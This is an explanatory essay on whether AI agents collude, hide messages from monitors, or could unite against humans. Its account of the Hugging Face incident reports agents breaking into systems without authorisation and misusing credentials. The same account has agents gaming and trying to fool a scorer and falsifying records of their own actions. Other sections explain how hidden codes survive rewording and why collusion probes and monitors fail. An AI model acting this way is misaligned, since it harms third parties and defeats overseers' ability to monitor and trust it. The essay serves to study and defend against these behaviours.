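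Mathew and colleagues (2024) found that models could develop simple hidden signals when training rewarded the outcome and an overseer penalised visible collusion. Denamganaï reports that, in one of their tests, receivers still recovered a one-bit signal more than 90% of the time after another program had reworded the message. One bit is only enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Motwani and colleagues report early work in which models learnt, from a reward alone, to encode and decode messages.

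So rewards during training can make models prone to collude even when their instructions don't tell them to. These experiments don't show that models are prone to collude before such training, or that they would collude without a reward for it.

Models can also respond to a reward during a task, without further training. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated a security incident with two agents working for different organisations. The sender knew which of four network connections was malicious but had instructions to keep this confidential. In each round, the sender wrote the receiver a summary of a public report, and the receiver chose a connection to block. The team scored a point if the receiver blocked the malicious one. A monitor read the report and each summary before delivery, and stopped any summary that seemed to disclose the secret.

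Neither agent received a code or an example of one, and the receiver never saw the right answer after a wrong guess. Each sender played ten games of 60 rounds, always with GPT-5.6 Sol as the receiver and monitor. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The table shows how often the monitor let messages through at the end and how often the receiver chose the right connection, counting blocked messages as failures.

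| Sender | Messages delivered | Right connection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 3.8% |

The receiver's success with Sol's messages depended on the rounds the two had already played. When Dineen and colleagues gave the same final messages to a receiver without that history, it scored 26.2%, close to chance. In a simpler task where the sender chose among four ready-made summaries, pairs that kept getting feedback after eight rounds finished about 29 points above pairs whose feedback stopped then.

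Rewording the messages was only a partial defence. When another agent rewrote the final messages from the Sol games, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. But in three new games with rewriting from the start, the pairs still reached 75% to 87.5%. Three games is a very small sample, and some of the rewritten messages also changed the facts.

These results are far better than GPT-4's 26%, although the two tests are too different to compare directly. By September 2026, the best pair could, after practice, pass two bits per message (enough to pick one of four options) almost without error. This is far less than a hidden conversation, but it could be enough to tell a partner which bid to make or which file to approve. The ability also varied greatly even among models from the same developer, such as Sol and Luna.

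It is harder to tell from this experiment whether models pass hidden messages unasked. The senders were explicitly told not to disclose the secret, so nobody had asked them to pass it on. But the team could not do better than chance unless the secret got through, so the agents had to either fail at the task or break the rule. The experiment therefore shows what some models do when a goal conflicts with a prohibition, but not whether they would collude if they could also succeed honestly.

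The sender may not always have intended to leak the secret either. If its summaries vary slightly with the secret, a receiver can gradually learn the pattern. In the simpler task, the senders' choices in the fourth round already contained more information than the receivers could use. An unintended leak still matters to whoever owns the secret, but it is not a conspiracy between the agents.

The task with ready-made summaries also included pairs of models from different developers. Sol recovered the secret from Claude Sonnet 5's choices well above chance, but Sonnet did no better than chance when Sol was the sender. In the security task, Opus 5 established communication with Sol in three of ten games. So agents from different companies can sometimes develop a private code, though in these experiments they did so much less reliably than two copies of Sol.

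### Has anyone seen it happen unprompted?

There is very little evidence that models hide messages without being instructed or rewarded to do so. Anwar and colleagues print a passage of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model whose wording is odd and hard to follow, and say it is unclear whether this is harmless or an attempt at a code. Strange wording can also be a by-product of training. Odd text is a poor sign of steganography anyway, because successful steganography should look normal.

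Agents can also communicate without permission and without steganography. Dineen and colleagues recount that in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of 2026, agents on separate tasks turned shared infrastructure into an unauthorised message board. This is evidence of unapproved coordination, but not of hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

Researchers may have missed some unprompted cases, since a well-hidden message is hard to spot. But the agents that did best in the tests had a shared goal, feedback and many rounds of practice together, all of which are missing when two agents meet once and have no reason to keep a secret.

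### Traits that pass without a sender or a plan

A model can also pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and train a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "cat".

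In subliminal learning, the teacher model isn't told to communicate anything, and there is no reward if the student comes to like cats. The information passes through training rather than conversation, so the student doesn't decode a message. Subliminal learning is therefore no evidence that models tend to collude.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required the teacher and student to have the same base model, meaning the same trained parameters before the experiment. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises their explanation, which is that imitating the teacher moves such a student's parameters in a similar direction to the teacher's. In a simplified version, the student starts with parameters θ and the teacher has θ + d, where the small change d causes the love of cats. If the matrix J describes how a change in parameters affects the numbers a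 model writes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

s = ηJᵀJd,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is d·s = η|Jd|², which can't be negative. So unless the trait has no effect on the numbers at all, learning to write the same numbers also moves the student towards the teacher's other traits. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, and the argument no longer guarantees any overlap.

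A teacher that is only prompted to love cats has no such change in its parameters. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that extends the explanation to this case. The prompt has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and training teaches the student a similar vector.

Most later results also show that shared origin matters a great deal. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a student with the same base model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher trained to count letters in words. In the strongest version, a student with the same base model reached 59.8% accuracy,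 compared with about 27% for the base model itself. A student from another family reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

But shared origin does not seem strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer between models that differed in their starting parameters, training data, size or architecture. Its experiments used models trained only to predict text, so the result may not apply as strongly to chat assistants. Other studies have found that preferences can pass between model families through ordinary prose, which can carry far more information about its author than a list of numbers.

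The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the student's parameters, but it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. In one test, a student trained with Qwen's usual system prompt named the wolf 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% of the time without a system prompt. The effect would be an unreliable way to spread a disposition if the trait appeared only under nearly the same prompt as in training.

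Subliminal learning is still relevant to whether AI systems might act alike. Developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones, so an unwanted trait could spread through a whole model family even if they screen the data for any mention of it. In most of these experiments the effect is much weaker between families, so it better explains similarity among one developer's models than united action by models from all developers.

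### Can a monitor find the hidden messages?

If the text doesn't reveal collusion, a monitor can examine a model's internal activity with a probe, a small classifier that takes that activity as input. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on simulated committees in which some agents were told to collude. They then tested the probes on simulated blackjack games in which colluding players secretly signalled information about the cards.

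AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluding case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. On the blackjack games, the best probing method for each of four models had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00, although its training data included no blackjack games. Language models that read the transcripts could not tell colluding games from honest ones without help. Even with examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet identified only 11 of 20 colluding games.

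No single method was best in every test, so an operator who had to choose one in advance might do worse. The probes also transferred only partly to collusion that arose without instructions, which is the kind a monitor would most need to find. In one environment where this kind of collusion arose, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding cases.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, showed that the near-perfect scores may not reflect collusion. In the earlier tests, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction but refused it. A probe built with Rose and colleagues' method scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, which is about chance.

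When Mohsin and Rahman included refusers in the training data, a new probe separated the two groups perfectly. But its score fell to 0.61 once they removed the instruction and the note about refusing from the agents' prompts, so it had mostly relied on that text. They then let agents choose whether to collude and trained a probe on those choices. This probe scored 0.73 with the instruction removed, which suggests that the agents' internal activity contains some trace of the decision itself.

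A score of 0.73 is too low for a useful alarm. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the probe caught 45% of attempts. If one group of agents in 1,000 colludes, then among a million groups the probe would catch 450 of the 1,000 colluding ones and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. Mohsin and Rahman also found that a threshold set on familiar cases no longer held false alarms to the intended rate when the prompts were worded differently.

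Probes did much better on agents whose collusive goal came from training instead of a prompt, scoring 0.995 in a test that Mohsin and Rahman had preregistered. This is encouraging because the prompt contained no instruction to collude that the probes could have detected. Mohsin and Rahman caution that the probes might have picked up some other trace of the training.

An outside monitor usually can't see inside other companies' models, but it may be able to observe how agents react to messages. Denamganaï's test replays a logged message with the same meaning in different words. If the wording carries a code, the partner should change its action, while an uninvolved copy of the partner's model should not. For each listener, the test calculates

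L = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of action a before and after the rewording. It then subtracts the outsider's average from the partner's. For instance, if the partner keeps its price in 90% of replays with the original wording and 30% with the new wording, its L is 0.6. If the outsider's behaviour doesn't change, the final score is 0.6 too.

In a simulated market, the score was 0.59 when two sellers had a private code and close to zero without one. A monitor that read only the speaking seller's messages found no collusion in any of 50 markets. A second monitor, which read all the sellers' messages, flagged 9 of the 10 markets where nobody was colluding, because honest sellers also talked about prices.

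The test has been tried in only one market and on one model, with a code and messages that Denamganaï supplied. It can't detect a code that depends on what an agent chooses to talk about, because rewording preserves the meaning. It could also miss a convention that copies of a model already share from training, since the outsider is a copy of the same model and would react to the wording too. Denamganaï suggests repeating the test with another developer's model as the outsider, which would show whether the convention depends on shared parameters.

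## Have AI agents colluded against the people or monitors overseeing them?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report (August 2026), OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, and nobody had asked them to work together.

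Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to one of its models. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

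The coordination was unprompted, unlike most of the hidden messaging in experiments. It is harder to establish why the agents coordinated.

### What the agents were trying to do

Each agent was working on a task from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through one specified weakness. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret string called a flag. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag.

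OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that a model had solved.

An agent with an impossible task started the board by asking for help. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that another model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that cheated. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags.

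Over the next few days, the agents put much of their effort into learning how to fool this imagined scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to find records that would show how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the motives stated in the written reasoning of 100 agents, all of which had joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, but the results suggest that learning how the scoring worked mattered more to the agents than stealing answers.

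| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

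The same model judged that about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, so small differences between rows mean little. The gap between 97 and 21 is large enough that it would remain even if many of the labels were wrong.

The agents' plan to fool the scorer is evidence against solidarity among AI systems, because they believed the scorer was another model. They may have thought of it as software rather than as a fellow agent, but in that case any loyalty they had did not extend to every AI system.

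### Who joined and who held back

Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched never used the board, though not necessarily because they refused to. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part when their task was harder and when they had more room to reason. An agent that solved its task quickly had little reason to look for help.

The figure of 700 out of 1,200 probably understates how readily agents joined the attack, because the 1,200 includes agents that were not on the board at the time. Of the 533 already active there as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% took part, though some only briefly.

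About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. As far as the investigators could tell, no other company's models took part.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A third kept using credentials it had no right to, but avoided anything that might shut down or delete Hugging Face's servers. Agents could use the board to restrain each other as well as to recruit each other. When one asked the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and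 the first agent complied.

No agent tried to warn a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of these wrote that reporting was not their task, and others that they saw no way to reach anyone, though they didn't look for one. The agents may have stayed silent because they were focused on their tasks, rather than to help the other agents. If so, they might also have failed to report a human intruder.

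The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. Exceptions included an agent that gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. About 7% of the agents also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, apparently to test ways of fooling the scorer.

OpenAI's staff had already found an earlier version of the board. On 27 June, they traced unusual network activity to agents exchanging messages through shared software, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The incident is a clear case of unauthorised coordination, but a weaker case of covert collusion against human overseers, because the agents did not disguise their messages on the board as something innocent.

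### Loyalty, a common goal or imitation?

The best evidence for loyalty is that some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. Several arranged for reports to reach the board only after their own runs had ended. One described this as altruistic because it would never see the report. Others ran experiments that were likely to crash their own systems, and some of those runs did end abruptly.

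The agents often believed they had little to lose by making these sacrifices. Once an agent had seen its flag, it expected the scorer to disqualify it, so it thought it had already lost. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated before ending its run for the others' benefit, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed the reports later dropped its own because it calculated that the risk to its task outweighed the value of what the others would learn.

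Some agents also came under pressure from other agents. One had promised to run a destructive experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing left to lose and could help hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have gone ahead, partly out of fairness. This resembles how people keep commitments to a team and need not involve attachment to AI systems as such.

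A common goal explains the agents' choice of projects, because a general method of fooling the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. But a purely self-interested agent would have let the others do the work and then used the result, and the investigators saw little sign of this. Copies of one model do have a selfish reason to contribute, because they tend to make the same choice, so if one waits, the others may well wait too. That reason does not apply to an agent whose run will end before the result arrives.

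OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a habit of cooperation learned in training. It trains its models to share work with other agents through an official tool, and cooperation helps in that setting. In rare cases during training, agents improvised channels when the tool was unavailable, and training reinforced this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

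This would explain why agents helped others without expecting a return. An agent that learnt over many tasks that sharing information leads to success may keep sharing even when it no longer benefits. But this explanation comes from the company that trained the model, and the outside investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

Imitation clearly contributed too. On 11 July, after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and another reproduced it, the share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Newcomers often took up an existing line of work without much deliberation. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

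The agents also came up with ideas independently. Two of them separately thought of personal mailboxes, and another group had set up a different board about five hours before the main one. Similar models in similar situations can arrive at the same idea without copying one another. The agents' trust in one another was also limited. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began using cryptographic signatures to prove who had written their messages.

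The record shows that the agents coordinated and did not merely act alike. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and the messages show agents dividing up work and responding to one another. None of the reasons in the table concerns the interests of AI systems as a group or hostility towards people.

But we can't tell from the record whether the agents acted out of loyalty to fellow agents, trained teamwork, or conformity. All the agents on the board were OpenAI models with similar tasks, and nobody varied the messages' apparent author. The agents might have helped human strangers with the same problem just as readily, as models did in the experiment that compared AI and human colleagues. Their written reasoning may not reveal what caused their choices, so it doesn't settle the question.

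One of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot in a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, using communication and concealment because they helped. The two views are compatible, since agents can cause serious damage together without being loyal to one another.

In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. Such a large drop would be surprising if the tendency came from a firm commitment to other agents, but the tests didn't measure whether the agents would still help one another.

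On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI research model found stored keys from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the shared software. Coordination of this kind can pass from one batch of agents to the next even if the two never run at the same time. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards. The behaviour may therefore not be specific to OpenAI's training, though these reports don't show that agents from different companies have worked together.

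### Do AI monitors go easy on related models?

The investigation relied on an AI monitor with a possible conflict of interest. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, even though it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When Sol described the agent that had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, it did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators found no specific lie, but could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them.

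This is a reason to distrust such a monitor, but it doesn't measure leniency. Sol read only transcripts from OpenAI's models, so we can't compare how it treated them with how it would treat unrelated models. A model that adopts the point of view of whatever it reads would be just as lenient toward a person or a competitor's model. Sol also made errors that helped nobody, such as overlooking a lot of data, and the investigators suspect that it sometimes exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

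Comparing rates would not establish favouritism either, because a monitor may catch fewer violations by its own model than by others only because the two share blind spots. Swapping the names on the transcripts would help separate the two explanations, as swapping the bylines would for the shop's advertisements.

Research by Roytburg and colleagues on models as graders suggests that blind spots can explain much apparent favouritism. But grading an answer is different from reporting misconduct, so this may not apply to monitors.

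Some evidence also suggests that a model will flag a related model's actions. OpenAI's coding product can have a second model review any action that requires special permissions. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on a set of records from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI calls the result preliminary and gives no exact rate. It also has an interest in showing that its commercial safeguards would have worked. The test doesn't show whether another developer's model would have caught more.

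Monitors can also miss collusion between models unrelated to them, as Claude models did in the blackjack games that Rose and colleagues used. Lack of ability explains that failure better than in-group preference does.

To collude with its monitor, an agent must send a signal that the monitor recognises, and the monitor must act on it against its instructions. Experiments on hidden messages show that some pairs of models can do the first, and experiments on peer protection suggest that some models might do the second. Using another developer's model as the monitor makes it less likely that the two will agree on a signal by chance, but doesn't remove weaknesses that all models share. The Hugging Face agents tried to trick the scorer rather than collude with it.

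### Testing groups of agents for collusion

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested under controlled conditions whether agents would collude without being told to. They gave groups of agents a shared task, such as allocating software jobs, scheduling meetings or transferring patients between hospitals. All the agents could write on a public channel. In the main test, two of them also had a private channel but were not told to use it against the others.

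To measure whether the pair gained from it, the researchers calculated each agent's regret, which is how many more points it could have scored by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage is

A = R(others) − R(pair),

where R is the average regret in each group. If the others each missed out on three points and the pair each missed out on one, the advantage is two. A language model, GPT-5.4, also read the messages and rated them for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers compared both measures with a control group that had only the public channel.

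The researchers tested 19 models. The table shows how many did worse than the control on each measure, first when the pair had no special instructions and then when they told the pair to maximise its joint score.

| Measure | No instruction | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Collusion rating higher by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

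Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel, but the count of 11 out of 19 is weak support for this. If the channel made no difference, each model would have about an even chance of scoring above its control, and 11 or more would do so about 32% of the time. By the same calculation, 15 or more would do so only about 1% of the time, so the instruction to favour the pair probably had a real effect.

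Even a real advantage might not come from collusion. Two agents with an extra channel can avoid choosing the same job, which raises their scores without harming anyone. In an example from the uninstructed test, one agent claims a job on the private channel and suggests that the two of them avoid duplicating work. The people in charge of the group would presumably want that. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more communication. Testing an extra channel that everyone could read would help separate them.

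Agents instructed to collude often planned to do so in their messages but then chose actions that did not carry out the plan. In the hospital task, coalitions achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent that controlled shared resources. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against other information both significantly reduced collusion.

Most of the groups consisted of copies of a single model, so the results can't show whether models from different developers would cooperate as readily. That question matters more for the idea of AI systems acting as a class.

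NARCBench, the set of tests Rose and colleagues built for their probes, measures whether a monitor can detect collusion, not whether agents tend to collude. Besides the blackjack games, it includes 50 committee scenarios for training detectors. Six other types of scenario, such as sabotaged code reviews and slanted news reports, test whether the detectors work in unfamiliar settings.

It is harder to detect a colluding group than a single dishonest agent, because the monitor doesn't know who belongs to the group. Among n agents, the number of possible groups with at least two members is

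2ⁿ − n − 1.

Five agents can form 26 different groups of two or more, and ten agents can form 1,013. A monitor could base its verdict on the most suspicious group or on the average across all groups. The better choice likely depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signs of collusion are.

The detectors did much worse on the six other types of scenario than on the committees or the blackjack games. In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman reran the published code for one model and reproduced its perfect score on the committees. On the six other types, the best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With false alarms limited to 1%, these methods caught only 17% to 23% of the collusion.

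Even those rates are rough, because no part of the benchmark had more than 36 honest cases. One false alarm in 36 cases is a rate of 2.8%, so a 1% limit on false alarms allows none. Rose and colleagues also cite a later study by Das and colleagues in which the colluding agents knew they were being monitored. The probes still mostly scored colluders higher than honest agents, but the share of colluders they caught at a fixed threshold could fall sharply.

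### Sellers that keep prices high

Agents that set prices can keep them high without exchanging messages. According to Rose and colleagues, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. Suppose two shops buy a lamp for £6 each and competition would keep the price at £8. If 100 people buy one, each shop sells 50 and makes £100. If both agents hold the price at £10 and 90 people still buy, each shop sells 45 and makes £180, while every buyer pays £2 more and ten people go without. The profit goes to the shops' owners, not the agents. Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that learning programs could arrive at such prices by trial and error, so the behaviour doesn't require loyalty between the sellers. The pricing would work the same way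 if the customers were AI agents too.

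## Could AI systems come to act as one class against humans?

AI systems would form a unified class if systems with different makers and owners acted together to benefit AI systems in general. A pricing agent, however, can harm buyers without considering who or what they are. There is no known case of such a class, so the dispute is about whether the conditions for one could arise.

Some arguments about AI takeover leave that question aside. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* examines what would happen if people kept building AI systems that coordinated to overthrow humanity, and is open about taking the coordination as a premise. This is a reasonable way to study what such systems could do, but it gives no reason to expect them to unite.

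### What a unified class would need

To act as one class, AI systems would have to recognise one another, share an interest and have some way to coordinate. Each would also need a reason not to abandon the others when it would gain by doing so.

Recognition is probably the easiest condition to meet. Models are unreliable at recognising even their own unlabelled text, but agents that trade or exchange messages can announce what they are. Checking that the announcement is true is harder. A person can pose as an AI system, and so can a monitor used to catch conspirators. Cryptographic signatures like those the Hugging Face agents used prove who wrote a message but don't show whose side the writer is on.

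AI systems with very different goals might all seek to stay in operation and gain resources and power, because these help with almost any goal. This idea, called instrumental convergence, is the usual basis for expecting AI systems to have a common interest. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) quotes an early version from Omohundro, who expected AI systems to have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless people built them otherwise. Boudry disputes the idea in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), arguing that it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

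Even if instrumental convergence is right, systems that want the same kind of thing can have conflicting interests. Two systems that both want a particular data centre, for example, are rivals for it. Escape from human control is more likely to be a common interest, because one system's escape need not prevent another's. But an escaped system may become a dangerous competitor to other systems, and a system that wants its owner's business to succeed could lose a great deal if people lost control of AI.

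Some pairs of models can develop a private code, though pairs from different developers have done so much less reliably than copies of the best model. Agents may not need a code to coordinate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes a form of reasoning that could let similar agents cooperate without any contact.

Suppose two agents each get 3 points if both stay loyal and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. Whatever the other agent does, defecting pays more. But suppose an agent believes that the other will make the same choice as itself with probability p. Loyalty is then worth 3p on average, and defection is worth

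p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

Loyalty is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, that is, when p is above 5/7 (about 71%). Copies of one model could easily be that confident about each other. Systems from different makers would have less reason to be. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It could also work in people's favour, because if people reward systems for exposing a plot, a copy that decides to expose it can expect the other copies to do the same.

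A plot gets harder to keep secret as more independent systems join it. If each of n systems keeps the secret with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is qⁿ. With q at 99%, that chance is 82% for 20 systems, 37% for 100 and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. But if the 1,000 systems are copies that always choose alike, the chance is still 99%. A unified class would have to include many different systems, so its plot would be much harder to keep secret than one among copies of a single model.

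### Why advanced systems might side with one another

Future AI systems may not differ much from one another. Hammond and colleagues note that only well-funded organisations can afford to build the most advanced models, so a small number of similar models may power a very large number of agents. These models also share much of their training data, and developers may train new ones on text written by older ones. If a million agents run on four models, a plot among them might need only four independent decisions to stay loyal to it.

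Hammond and colleagues mainly worry that such agents will fail together because they will share weaknesses and biases. These shared weaknesses could make a bad disposition in one model appear everywhere people use it, even without solidarity among the agents.

AI systems may also be better at making agreements with one another than with people. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) suggests that they could exchange parts of their internal representations instead of putting complicated ideas into words. A negotiation that would take people days might take AI systems seconds. The post compares people to cats, which are good at getting humans to feed them but have no influence over the vets and owners who cooperate to neuter them.

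Bayesian Investor is partly responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who expects very advanced systems to cooperate so well that they function as one. In the ideal case, the systems read one another's code, work out how much control each could expect to win in a conflict, and adopt a joint goal that gives each at least that much.

Systems with different goals might accept this because they can each get more by dividing a resource than by fighting over it. Suppose a fight between two equally matched systems would destroy a fifth of the resource. Each would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80%, so each would get 40% on average. Any division that gives both more than 40% is better for both. If people have no power to disrupt the deal, neither system needs to leave anything for them.

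Rivalry between AI systems would therefore not be enough to protect people. European powers fought one another for centuries and still divided most of Africa among themselves. They didn't need any loyalty to Europeans as such; they only had to expect to gain more by dividing the land than by fighting over it. AI systems that made a similar bargain would be a coalition of convenience rather than a class in the full sense, but that distinction would not help the people they excluded.

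The bargain works only if each system can trust the others. Bayesian Investor doubts that an explicit formula will fully describe an advanced system's values, and notes that a system might lie about which code it is running. The post also says cooperation this close is unlikely while AI systems are at roughly human level, because evolution has made humans unusually good at modelling one another and developers have less reason to give AI systems that skill. The post made that guess in 2022, and developers have since begun training some agents to work in teams, which gives them a reason to develop the skill.

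### Why they might not

Eric Drexler rejects the "us versus them" picture. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed organising advanced AI as many specialised services instead of a few independent agents. His later article *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, published on AI Prospects, adapts the report's argument about collusion. He accepts that individual systems may be untrustworthy and asks what conditions would make them unable to rely on one another.

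| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| The plot works even if some defect | The plot fails if anyone defects |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Restricted communication |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | One-off decisions that others can't see |
| Everyone knows these conditions hold | Systems lack knowledge of their situation |

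Drexler thinks good engineering already favours the right-hand column. A company that wants a reliable plan would have several different systems propose plans and others look for faults in them, and any honest critic could expose a deceptive proposal. People would choose a plan, and separate agents would carry it out. Each system would see only the information its task required.

The Hugging Face incident partly tests this list. More than a thousand agents coordinated, but they were very similar, could write to one another freely and saw the results of one another's work. The attack went ahead even though some agents declined to join. The case fits Drexler's argument and suggests that having many agents offers little protection when the other conditions favour collusion.

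The agents tried to fool a scorer they had only imagined, which also shows how much a lack of information can matter. More capable systems that conspired might make fewer such mistakes, but they would face the same difficulty in principle.

People who expect advanced systems to cooperate answer that something much more intelligent than its designers would see through these arrangements and find a way to cooperate that nobody had foreseen. This is hard to refute because it doesn't specify the way, and hard to test because any failure to collude can be put down to the system not being intelligent enough. Drexler argues only that people can avoid collusion among advanced systems, not that they will.

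Bayesian Investor thinks Drexler's measures against collusion are not prohibitively burdensome, but doubts that a typical software developer would adopt them without widespread concern about collusion. Bayesian Investor estimates a 50% chance that they would provide enough time to find a more lasting solution. Drexler designed the measures for a structure that one careful operator controls, whereas agents that belong to thousands of companies and can contact one another over the internet are much more loosely organized.

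Companies can have a reason to expose misconduct by each other's AI systems. If one company's agent discovers that a competitor's agent is cheating its customers, the first company profits from exposing it. AI systems also need not side with each other when bargaining with people, because a weaker system may do better by joining people against the strongest system than by joining the strongest system against people.

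But an AI system would have to believe that people could keep their promises. If it expects AI systems to become steadily more powerful, it may doubt that people will still be able to protect or reward an informer in a few years, and it may prefer to wait. An AI system therefore gains most from siding with people while they still control the electricity, the computers and the money.

The experiments on favouritism give some further reason to doubt that AI systems would act as one class. Models generally preferred text labelled as human-written and treated human and AI colleagues similarly, which would be surprising if belonging to a class of AI systems mattered much to them. But AI systems as a group had little at stake in these tests, so the results are weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do with a real chance of escaping control.

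Goedecke describes on his blog a model that cooperated with another instance after identifying a benefit to its own task. He concludes that current models don't cooperate by default or treat another instance's task as their own. His conclusion doesn't hold for every model, because the Hugging Face agents sometimes helped others when they could expect nothing in return. Training in teamwork may explain the difference.

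Competition could also make AI systems hostile to one another. Hammond and colleagues warn that developers who select systems for beating other agents might end up selecting for vengefulness and spite towards outsiders, as evolution may have done in humans. In a contest between AI systems, the outsiders would be the competing systems.

### Would evolution turn AI systems against people?

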